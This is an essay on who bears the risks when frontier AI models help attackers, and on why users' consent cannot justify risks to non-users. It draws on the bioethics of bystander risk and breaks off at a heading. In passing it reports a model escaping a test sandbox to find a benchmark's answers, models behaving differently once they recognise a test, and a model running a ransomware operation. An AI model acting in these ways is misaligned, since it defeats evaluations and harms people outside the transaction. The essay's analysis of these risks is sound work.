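# AI risks to non-users and the limits of informed consent

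## Who bears the risk when an AI model can help an attacker

Risks to non-users are the risks people face from someone else's use of an AI model. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients may be harmed even though they have no agreement with the criminal or the company that built the model. People in this position are called bystanders in tort law and research ethics, and usually non-users or third parties in debates about AI policy.

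Informed consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily, knowing and understanding what it is for. It justifies many acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as surgery. The users of an AI model give a version of it when they accept the developer's terms, but the patients exposed to these risks do not. It is therefore unclear what could make the developer's decision to release the model legitimate towards the patients. A legitimate decision is one that the developer was entitled to make, whether or not it turned out well.

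This section concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, as do Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model can write text, software and much else. The developer may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause serious harm, such as assisting a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. Such capabilities tend to develop alongside ordinary skills. For example, a model that can repair a flaw in a program can often find one to exploit.

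### From the developer to the victim

The developer decides what to train a model on, which requests it will refuse and who may use it. Anthropic, for instance, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply for access through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic earns revenue by charging $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends to the model and $40 per million that the model writes back.

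Developers also change these settings after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In September the company became stricter about hacking. It chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5 and was still working to reduce the false alarms, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A looser filter helps biologists and the company that charges them, but any added risk falls mostly on other people, who are also the ones protected when a stricter filter inconveniences honest programmers.

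Most people use AI models for ordinary purposes. An attacker may be a customer who violates the terms of service or someone using a stolen account. If the model's weights are open, the attacker doesn't need an account. The attacker chooses the target, keeps the ransom or the stolen data, and runs some risk of arrest.

The victims of an attack have little choice about the risk. A hospital can update its software and keep backups, but its patients cannot, and they may never have heard of the model. Neither the developer's costs nor the user's bill includes the patients' losses, so economists would call those losses an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it. Courts decide whether the people harmed can recover anything from the developer.

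### Three kinds of harm

Some harms from AI fall on the user, as when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, takes the wrong dose it suggests and falls ill. Others fall on a party to a contract. Suppose a software firm delivers code that a model wrote, the code fails, and the client loses a week of orders. The firm and the client could have agreed in advance who would pay for such a loss and set the price accordingly. The hospital's patients, by contrast, had no part in using the model and no contract to negotiate.

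Many real cases put more than one group at risk. Ransomware that shuts down a retailer hurts the retailer, the suppliers who have contracts with it, and the customers whose addresses leak. An office worker who connects a model to a mailbox puts at risk the messages of everyone who has written to that address. A person can also be both a user and a non-user of the same model. A nurse who pays for a chatbot is a user when planning a holiday with it, but a non-user when a stranger uses it to attack the nurse's hospital, because the nurse has no part in the stranger's plans.

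Harms can also be sorted by intent. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, separates malicious use of AI systems from malfunction. Malfunctions can reach outsiders too. Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Deliberate attack is still the clearest case for thinking about consent, since nobody could suppose that the victim agreed to it.

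### How evaluators measure uplift

A model that explains how a lock works adds little to the danger of burglary if every library has a book on the subject. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available means. In the classic design, they randomly assign people to two groups that do the same task, one with access to the model and the other with only a search engine. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it. Evaluators can make a similar comparison between software agents by giving one a model, or a piece of training, that the other lacks.

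If p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model and p₀ the chance without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. The extra harm that other people should expect is then roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

where N is the number of attempts and L the average loss from a successful one. Take an invented case: 1,000 people attempt some fraud each year, and a model raises their success rate from 1 percent to 3 percent. The expected number of successful frauds goes from 10 to 30, and nobody can name the 20 additional victims in advance. The formula also holds N fixed, although an easier crime will tempt more people to try it.

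### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so biology studies use harmless stand-ins. For its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave 16 participants a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 a problem about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen participants on the first problem and 14 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

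The exercise is good evidence that the model saves time, but much weaker evidence that it would enable anyone to build a working weapon. The participants and graders also estimated the figures for work without the model, which is weaker evidence than the output of a second group working without it.

Anthropic uses such results to judge its models against two thresholds that it set itself. CB-1 concerns the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 the synthesis of novel ones. The company puts Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees. Anthropic also placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities but shares several of the weaknesses that kept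 Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the episode did not expose the public. It does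 illustrate how much outsiders depend on layers of protection they cannot inspect.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is firmer, because a test can use real software and the attempt either works or fails. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the company's first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new ways to exploit them. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel, or core, and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

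Astra also scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4 percent on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and the benchmark tracks how far a model gets towards exploiting them. A perfect score means that ExploitBench can no longer measure differences between stronger models. In November OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical as well, EconoTimes reported.

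Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Opus 5.5 then equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card, but Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

These results have made part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. The report is the closest thing the field has to a shared scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, according to PR Newswire (2026). In February they judged that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited". They cited agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and could not recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.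 Seven months later OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step. A whole criminal operation takes more than that, but less of it now needs a skilled person.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by November 4. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it also loses much of its power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. When British and American government institutes tested the previous model, Kimi K3, it helped with exploit development and offensive operations, and its safeguards blocked neither, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

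Moonshot noticed that its models' hacking skill rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. For the open release, it removed both but kept general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the comparison that followed, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protective measures switched on. An agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of what the program ran. The released model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks.

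| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | K3.1 Pro by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. How much protection outsiders received depends on which model an attacker was already using. An attacker who has the DeepSeek model gains little from K3.1 Pro, at least on this test, while one who had been relying on K3 gains a great deal.

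Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. It says it aims to keep open releases from pushing hacking ability past what the best existing models can already do, and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released three months or more earlier, according to Maier. But closed models have filters, and their developers can cancel users' accounts, so an attacker may get more from a somewhat weaker model without these safeguards. Moonshot's standard also allows open models more hacking ability whenever closed models improve. Its motives may have been mixed as well, since AsiaOne reported that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware. Even so, the company published a model that was worse at something some of its users would have valued, and most of the people the change protects are not its customers.

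### From test scores to real attacks

Such scores may overstate or understate the risk of real attacks, and how well they predict them is uncertain. Moonshot's agents had a hint and the source code, which a real intruder often lacks, but they had only three attempts, while a real intruder can keep trying for weeks. The gap between tests and real attacks is wider in biology, because good written instructions do not supply materials, equipment or practical skill. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Safety Report's experts found substantial uncertainty about how much models raise the real-world risk, given such practical barriers. Newer tests are designed to narrow this gap. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes one in which Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify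 the DNA of three benign organisms and plan checks on the results. The laboratory was simulated, so the model did not face the ordinary mishaps of bench work.

Mowshowitz worries instead about what developers do with the numbers. Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold, and Mowshowitz doubts that the company's method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

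Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic audits its models' behaviour with tools that read their internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits concern conduct, so they do not directly undermine the hacking scores. But if a model refuses a harmful request because it has recognized a test, the refusal is poor evidence of how it would respond to an attacker.

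### What non-users gain

Non-users benefit from these models too, often without knowing it. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers, and once they repair it, everyone who relies on the program is safer. Moonshot defends open weights on this ground, arguing that they let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then more widely for defence, through a program named Daybreak Blue. Withholding a capability therefore also deprives outsiders of some protection. The Safety Report's experts warned that it is difficult to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work, Inside Privacy notes.

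The gains and losses may fall on different people, though. A large bank has engineers who can run a new model over its code and install the fixes within days. A small clinic with an old records system may wait months for fixes, while attackers can use an open model from the day its weights are released. A release may therefore raise the risk for the clinic's patients even if it lowers the risk for the population as a whole.

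## What informed consent permits, and how medicine treats risks to outsiders

Medicine has some of the strictest rules for informed consent. For most of history, doctors decided what was best for patients and told them little, but that changed during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent essential to any experiment, and doctors also came to need consent for ordinary treatment such as surgery.

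### The conditions for valid consent

When people consent, they permit someone else to do a particular thing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a man who lets a physician examine him for testicular cancer. His consent covers only that examination.

A patient's consent is valid if he has the capacity to decide, the physician has told him what matters, he understands it, and he agrees voluntarily. If a patient lacks capacity, doctors turn to instructions he wrote earlier or to a proxy, often a relative. Courts once required doctors to disclose only what doctors customarily mention. Many now require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and a stricter standard requires them to disclose what the particular patient would want to know.

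Ensuring that people understand information is harder than disclosing it. Even after a plain explanation, many participants in medical trials overestimate how much the trial will help them, an error researchers call the therapeutic misconception. Some philosophers think such consent is still valid, as long as the researchers gave participants a fair chance to understand. Consent is not voluntary if it results from coercion, which most philosophers define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. An offer of money is not a threat, though a very tempting offer may impair a person's judgment.

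### Waiver and veto

By consenting to an operation, a patient waives their claim against being cut and releases the surgeon from the corresponding duty. Some philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, because the same cut would otherwise be an assault. But consent removes only duties owed to the person who gives it. If the operation also endangers someone in the next bed, the surgeon has a separate duty to that person, which the patient's consent does not remove.

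A patient's refusal works as a veto. A Jehovah's Witness of sound mind may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and the doctors must accept this even if they all agree that the transfusion would save the patient's life. Patients may also change their minds after consenting.

A patient's veto can be overridden to protect other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention without consent "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". A health authority may therefore isolate a person with a dangerous infection who would rather go home. No matching exception allows a patient's consent to override danger to outsiders.

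### Why consent matters, and whether the reasons extend to strangers

Philosophers disagree about why consent has this power. If one of their explanations also applied to strangers, a participant's consent might permit more than the waiver account suggests, or strangers might have a right to be asked for their own consent.

The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects patients, who usually know their own interests better than a doctor does and care about them more. This cannot be the whole explanation, since doctors must also respect refusals that are plainly bad for the patient's health. It also doesn't justify consenting on a stranger's behalf, because a volunteer in a trial has no special knowledge of a stranger's interests and may have little reason to guard them.

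Since the 1970s, the most influential reason for requiring informed consent has been autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life by their own plans. But autonomy does not entitle people to decide everything that affects their health. A patient who refuses to wait in line for a transplant has no right to the next available organ, even if the refusal is sincere and well informed, because other patients have claims to it. One therefore has to settle which decisions are a person's own before appealing to autonomy. If a stranger could catch a disease from a volunteer, that risk is more the stranger's business than the volunteer's, so autonomy may be a reason to ask the stranger but not to treat the volunteer's consent as the stranger's.

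Others appeal to self-ownership, an idea associated with John Locke, which holds that people have property in their own bodies. This explains why it is wrong to touch people against their will even when the touch is harmless. It explains less well why doctors must inform patients, since property owners seldom have a right to an explanation. Owners can give permission only for their own property, so the participant cannot waive the stranger's rights. Because the stranger owns a body too, self-ownership gives the stranger a strong claim to be asked.

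Requiring consent may also prevent abuse, because doctors who must explain themselves and obtain agreement find it harder to deceive, coerce or exploit patients. Critics reply that this does not fully explain the requirement, since a doctor should explain again when a patient has misunderstood an honest explanation, even though no one has abused the patient. Preventing abuse is also a weak reason to require consent from strangers, because a researcher who never meets them has no occasion to lie to or bully them but can still expose them to an infection.

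Some philosophers add that consent rules preserve public trust, without which people would avoid doctors and refuse to join studies. This reason does extend to outsiders, since if a trial spread a disease to a nearby town, the residents would probably trust researchers less. But researchers could keep the residents' trust by containing the disease, without asking each of them for permission.

### Consent compared with notice, acceptance and contract

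Notice, disclosure and contract resemble informed consent but require less. An AI company gives notice by posting a warning where a new user can find it. It makes a disclosure when it tells the user something specific, such as that the model sometimes gets drug doses wrong. Neither requires the user to agree to anything. A user who ticks a box to accept the terms, perhaps without reading them, usually forms a contract, which is a set of promises that a court can enforce.

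A contract can bind someone who misunderstood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most commercial transactions, the law does not require the seller to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. A person who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot take back their consent, whereas a patient can withdraw from treatment. Assumption of risk is a separate legal defence in which a defendant argues that the injured person knowingly accepted the danger.

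By medical standards, ticking a box is weak evidence that users have given informed consent, even to risks to themselves. Developers could improve users' consent with clearer warnings, a test of understanding and an easy way to withdraw, but non-users would still not have consented.

### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research is a test of what very good consent can do, because many studies endanger people who are not in them. In the United States, committees called institutional review boards must approve most research on people. The federal rules they apply require researchers to minimize risks to subjects but do not mention risks to others, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*. Some writers therefore doubt that the boards should consider risks to outsiders at all. Others reply that researchers have the same duty as anyone else to avoid causing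 harm, and that boards should act when they can identify and prevent such harm.

Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) that American rules still set no specific limit on risks to nonparticipants and do not require their consent. The law therefore allows researchers to expose outsiders to risks that it would forbid for a participant who had not consented. Steel reports the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

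Some HIV studies illustrate this gap. To learn whether a treatment has brought lasting remission, researchers ask participants to stop taking their usual drugs. The virus may return, and a participant may then infect a sexual partner. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* introduces a collection of papers that includes one such case. Partners normally receive no warning or advice on reducing the risk, and researchers do not always offer them preventive drugs. In some studies the participant has a chance of remission or cure, but the interruption cannot directly benefit the partner.

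Researchers could ask a participant's regular partner for consent, but contacting the partner may reveal that the participant has HIV. The collection therefore considers other measures, such as requiring counselling on safer sex and excluding candidates who refuse it.

### Xenotransplantation

Xenotransplantation is the transplant of an animal's organs, tissues or cells into a human. A patient close to death may have good reason to accept a large risk. But the transplant might give the patient an animal infection, and if that infection could spread between people, it might reach the patient's family, hospital staff and eventually people who had never heard of the operation.

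The patient's consent can cover the surgery, the drugs that follow it and the chance of dying from the infection. A spouse could also agree to the risk of living with the patient. But if the disease spread further, it would reach people whom nobody could identify beforehand. Steel notes that the danger to them is a main concern in the ethics of xenotransplantation, and that some writers have raised the possibility of seeking a community's consent. But one town's consent would not cover the next town if the infection spread there. People whom an attacker might harm with an AI model are in a similar position, since they too are unknown when someone else makes the decision that exposes them.

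### The proposed Zika infection trials

The fullest discussion of bystander risk concerns a trial that reviewers declined to approve. In 2016, during a Zika epidemic in the Americas, scientists proposed a human challenge trial to two US government research bodies. In such a trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, but also through sex and from a pregnant woman to her fetus. Most infected adults have mild symptoms or none, but in a fetus the virus can cause microcephaly (an abnormally small head) and severe brain damage.

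The two bodies convened an independent panel of nine people, including ethicists, a neurologist and two obstetricians. One member, Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University, had been writing about bystanders in medical research since 2005. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), examined the risks to volunteers and to outsiders separately.

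For volunteers, the main known danger was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The best estimate was 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 infections, so the expected number of cases in a trial that infected 20 people was well under 0.01. The panel considered the known risks comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people, although much about the disease remained uncertain.

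The risks to outsiders were harder to estimate. A fetus could be harmed only if a volunteer passed the virus, directly or through a mosquito, to someone who was pregnant or soon would be. A registry of infected pregnant women in the United States found birth defects in 11 percent of cases where exposure came in the first three months, while a Brazilian study found abnormalities in as many as 55 percent. Nobody knew how long a volunteer could infect others. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, and officials advised men to wait at least six months before trying to conceive.

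Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for protecting these outsiders especially strongly. Outsiders usually have not consented, may not know they are in danger, and may be unknown to the researchers. Some, such as children, cannot consent or protect themselves. The public also reacts more strongly to risks that people have not chosen, and vaccine research needs public trust.

The panel concluded that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". It gave no number for near-zero, but compared the proposal with malaria and dengue challenge trials, where researchers could reduce the risk that far by isolating volunteers until they tested negative. The limit applies no matter how well the volunteers understand the trial or how willing they are to take part.

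### What the panel required instead of bystanders' consent

Most of the panel's recommendations for protecting outsiders concern containment. Researchers could keep volunteers in hospital until they were free of the virus, run the trial where no mosquitoes could spread it, and require effective contraception. They might also enrol only women. A male volunteer could infect a partner who knew nothing about the trial and then became pregnant, whereas researchers could screen and counsel a female volunteer. Enrolling only women therefore shifts part of the risk from someone who has not consented to someone who has, though a fetus would be an outsider in either case.

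Containment also limits the volunteers' freedom. Research subjects may normally leave a study at any time. A Zika volunteer who withdrew could stop researchers from collecting more data, but might have to stay in isolation. The panel compared this to quarantine and asked for similar safeguards: researchers should show that confinement is necessary and the least restrictive option, and volunteers should be able to challenge it. Volunteers should also know about this restriction before they agree to join.

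If an outsider caught the virus anyway, the panel wanted the trial's sponsors to provide free care and compensation for financial losses, backed by insurance. It left open what the parents of a child harmed by the virus should receive. It also recommended that researchers consult the surrounding community before starting and adjust the trial's design where appropriate. None of the recommendations required consent from volunteers' partners, neighbours or anyone else outside the trial.

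The trial also had to be worth the risk. The panel asked whether deliberately infecting people was the best way to answer an important question, not just a reasonable one. Learning more about the virus was not enough, because researchers could do that by studying animals and natural infections. Speeding up a vaccine might be enough if regulators and companies would use the results, but the panel heard no firm evidence that they would. The case for the trial would be strongest if the epidemic faded and ordinary vaccine trials became impossible, which had not yet happened.

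In February 2017 the panel therefore judged the trial premature. Two of its members, Palacios and Shah, wrote in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* (2019) that the two main obstacles were the unknown risk to bystanders and doubt about whether the trial was needed. The panel thought that researchers could already put a thorough consent process in place, with repeated discussions and tests of understanding, but that the trial was not yet justifiable even with fully informed and willing volunteers.

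### The trial goes ahead

Anna Durbin, the Johns Hopkins researcher who later ran the trial, thought the danger to outsiders was small. She said in IRB Advisor's *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed* that more than 40,000 travel-associated cases had led to only about 40 known cases of sexual transmission, or about one in 1,000. The true rate may have been higher, because most people who catch the virus have no symptoms and may never get tested. Durbin also acknowledged a lack of good data on how long people shed live virus, which was the panel's main worry.

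By 2019 both obstacles had shrunk. Palacios and Shah reported that researchers had learned most infected people could transmit the virus for only about 30 days, and that the epidemic had faded so much that a large vaccine trial no longer seemed feasible. They now thought a challenge trial could have considerable value, subject to independent review and a plan to protect bystanders.

Durbin's team completed the first Zika challenge trial in 2023. The team infected 20 of the 28 women enrolled and gave the other eight a placebo, according to Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023). All 20 developed mild illness and stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus. Participants continued to use contraception for two months. The team then began a similar study in men, partly to find out how long semen remains infectious. US regulators and the World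 Health Organization judged the method safe and scientifically important, Reuters reported in *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments*.

The trial became acceptable because researchers knew more about transmission and needed the results more. They could also contain the danger, which came from a small number of people who would stop being infectious within weeks. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no comparable way to contain them.

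### Disagreements about bystander risk

After reviewing the Zika proposal, members of the panel wrote a commentary in *Science*. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) proposed a new form of review to handle such cases more systematically. The lead author, Seema Shah, explained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that review boards must protect a study's subjects, but "no one is on the hook" for other people.

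Under the proposal, research funding agencies would look for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, or whose risks are contentious and whose social value depends heavily on circumstances. A small group drawn from a national list of scientists, ethicists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives would assess each study and publish its opinion. This would make someone responsible for considering risks to outsiders, but outsiders could not veto a study.

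*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* records the view that researchers should seek consent from the outsiders at risk, from the local community, or from both. It adds that researchers could avoid the need for this consent by isolating volunteers to reduce the risk to near zero, although isolation is a heavy burden on them.

Steel argues that a general right to refuse risk is impossible. Nearly every study affects outsiders in some way, even if only by making it harder to park near the clinic, so if outsiders had this right, one objector could stop them all. In Steel's everyday example, driving slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If both people could veto the risk to themselves, the driver would have no permissible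 choice.

This is a strong argument against giving every person a veto over every risk. It does not show that researchers may impose large risks on strangers, and it does not undermine the Zika panel's limit, because the panel never proposed such a veto. But a "near-zero" risk has to be measured against a baseline. In a region where a disease is already common, one extra infection from a trial may add little to the danger residents already face. Researchers and others interviewed for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* disagreed sharply about such cases. An African scientist thought the added risk was often insignificant, while a researcher from a high-income country emphasized unlikely but severe outcomes. An AI developer raises the same issue when it argues that its model adds little to what attackers can already do.

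Segal and Wendler (2024) observe in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that regulations around the world set no upper limit on the risks that consenting adults may take in research, yet most review committees regard some risks as too high even with consent. If committees sometimes refuse to let volunteers take a risk they have agreed to, they have even more reason to limit the risks to people outside the study who have not agreed.

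### Computer security research and the Menlo Report

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they study criminals online. Suppose researchers take control of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, to see how it works. The computers belong to thousands of people who do not know about the study. A mistaken command could crash a machine that a hospital depends on, and the researchers may have no way to find the owners and ask permission.

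Review boards had sometimes overlooked such studies or considered them outside their responsibility, so security researchers met informally to draw up their own principles. The US Department of Homeland Security published these in 2012 as the Menlo Report. The report adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

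The Menlo Report extends respect for persons to people whom research affects but does not target. Researchers should first identify everyone with a stake in the project, including those who may benefit, those who may be harmed and those whose consent they need. They should then reduce the likely harms, distribute burdens fairly, and be open about their methods and results. They should also have a response plan for foreseeable harms and a contingency plan for unlikely but serious ones. In the botnet case, the researchers might only watch traffic and decide in advance whom to call if a machine failed.

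These principles fit the problem of AI misuse better than the medical rules do, because they address harm that spreads through networks to people nobody can name. But they were written for research. They would apply if a developer tested its model's hacking skills on other people's live systems, yet the developer could sell the finished model without following them, because that would be a commercial decision. The boundary between research and ordinary operations is not always clear, however, and the Menlo Report lists their overlap among the field's special difficulties.

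## Why users cannot consent on behalf of non-users

The Zika panel limited the risk to outsiders no matter how willing the volunteers were. A developer that relies on its users' agreement to justify releasing a dangerous model meets the same obstacle, for the following reasons:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people needs a justification that holds for those people.
2. Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it.
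3. Attacks that a model makes easier fall largely on people who have not consented to the risk.
4. Telling users more changes what they know, but not whose claims they can waive.

Users' consent, however well informed, therefore cannot justify imposing the risk on non-users. The release may still be justified in some other way, perhaps by its benefits or by a public decision to allow it.

### Why imposing a risk needs a justification

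The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares two people who each throw a brick from a high building. One aims at a passer-by, and the other does not check whether anyone is below. Most people would think the careless thrower also acted wrongly, even if the brick hit nobody.

This judgment is hard to turn into a rule. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight chance of violating someone's rights also violates them. If it does, nobody may drive in a town where other people live. If it doesn't, there should be some probability at which a risk begins to violate rights, but Nozick saw no credible way to set it, since stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) reports that many philosophers still accept a right not to be put at risk, and tries to solve the puzzles by separating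 how probable a harm is from how normal it would be.

The encyclopedia's entry treats the right as one that good reasons can override. Reciprocity may be such a reason. Drivers slightly endanger their neighbours, for example, but the neighbours may drive too, and everyone gains from the arrangement. The first premise requires only a reason of this kind, so it does not give each person the veto that Steel showed to be unworkable.

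Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total good and bad effects, may reject even this modest demand and ask only whether the gains from a release exceed the losses, whoever bears them. But they have no reason to rely on users' consent either, because on their view consent does not in itself justify the losses.

### Whose claims users can waive

Consent normally waives only a person's own claims. A parent can agree to a child's operation, and a relative can speak for an unconscious patient, but their role gives them this authority and obliges them to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's customers have no such role toward non-users, and they have their own reasons for wanting the product.

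Better disclosure would not give users the authority to consent for non-users. Most internet users do not read the terms of the services they join, as Kane (2026) notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, but even users who read and understood every word could consent only for themselves.

*The Mirage of Product Safety* argues that businesses must not make deceptively dangerous products, and that this duty comes from the general duty of honest dealing, not from a separate duty of product safety. This is plausible for a motorcycle, because a buyer who knows the danger can decide not to ride, but much less plausible when the danger falls on someone else, because a seller can be completely honest with the buyer about a risk to a stranger.

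### Who the victims are

Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes individual risks, which people mostly choose, from societal risks, which they mostly do not. The paper's examples are eating a lot of saturated fat and living near a liquefied natural gas plant. An AI model creates both kinds of risk, sometimes for the same person.

Attackers choose victims for their money, data or political importance, and have no reason to spare people who avoid AI. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that a language model carried out the entire JadePuffer ransomware operation in July 2026, the first documented case of its kind. In a separate attack, someone used freely available software to have a model hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance, which holds taxpayers' records whether or not they use AI.

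Expert opinion partly supports the premise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They put the chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 21 percent, or 12 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable groups, and held general-purpose developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks.

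These ratings do not measure what share of the harm would fall on non-users, and they show users facing nearly as much danger as everyone else. A stronger reason to accept the premise is that even users who become victims have rarely agreed to be attacked.

### When the user is the attacker

In a deliberate attack, the user who accepted the developer's terms may be the attacker. An extortionist who targets a hospital and understands everything the model can do has given well-informed consent, but only to risks to themselves, such as arrest or a damaged computer. They cannot waive the claims of the hospital's patients. If the extortionist uses a stolen account, the person who accepted the terms may know nothing about the crime.

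More disclosure could even increase the risk to non-users. If a developer discloses that a model can write working exploits, honest programmers may handle it more carefully, but criminals will also learn which model to buy.

### A worked example

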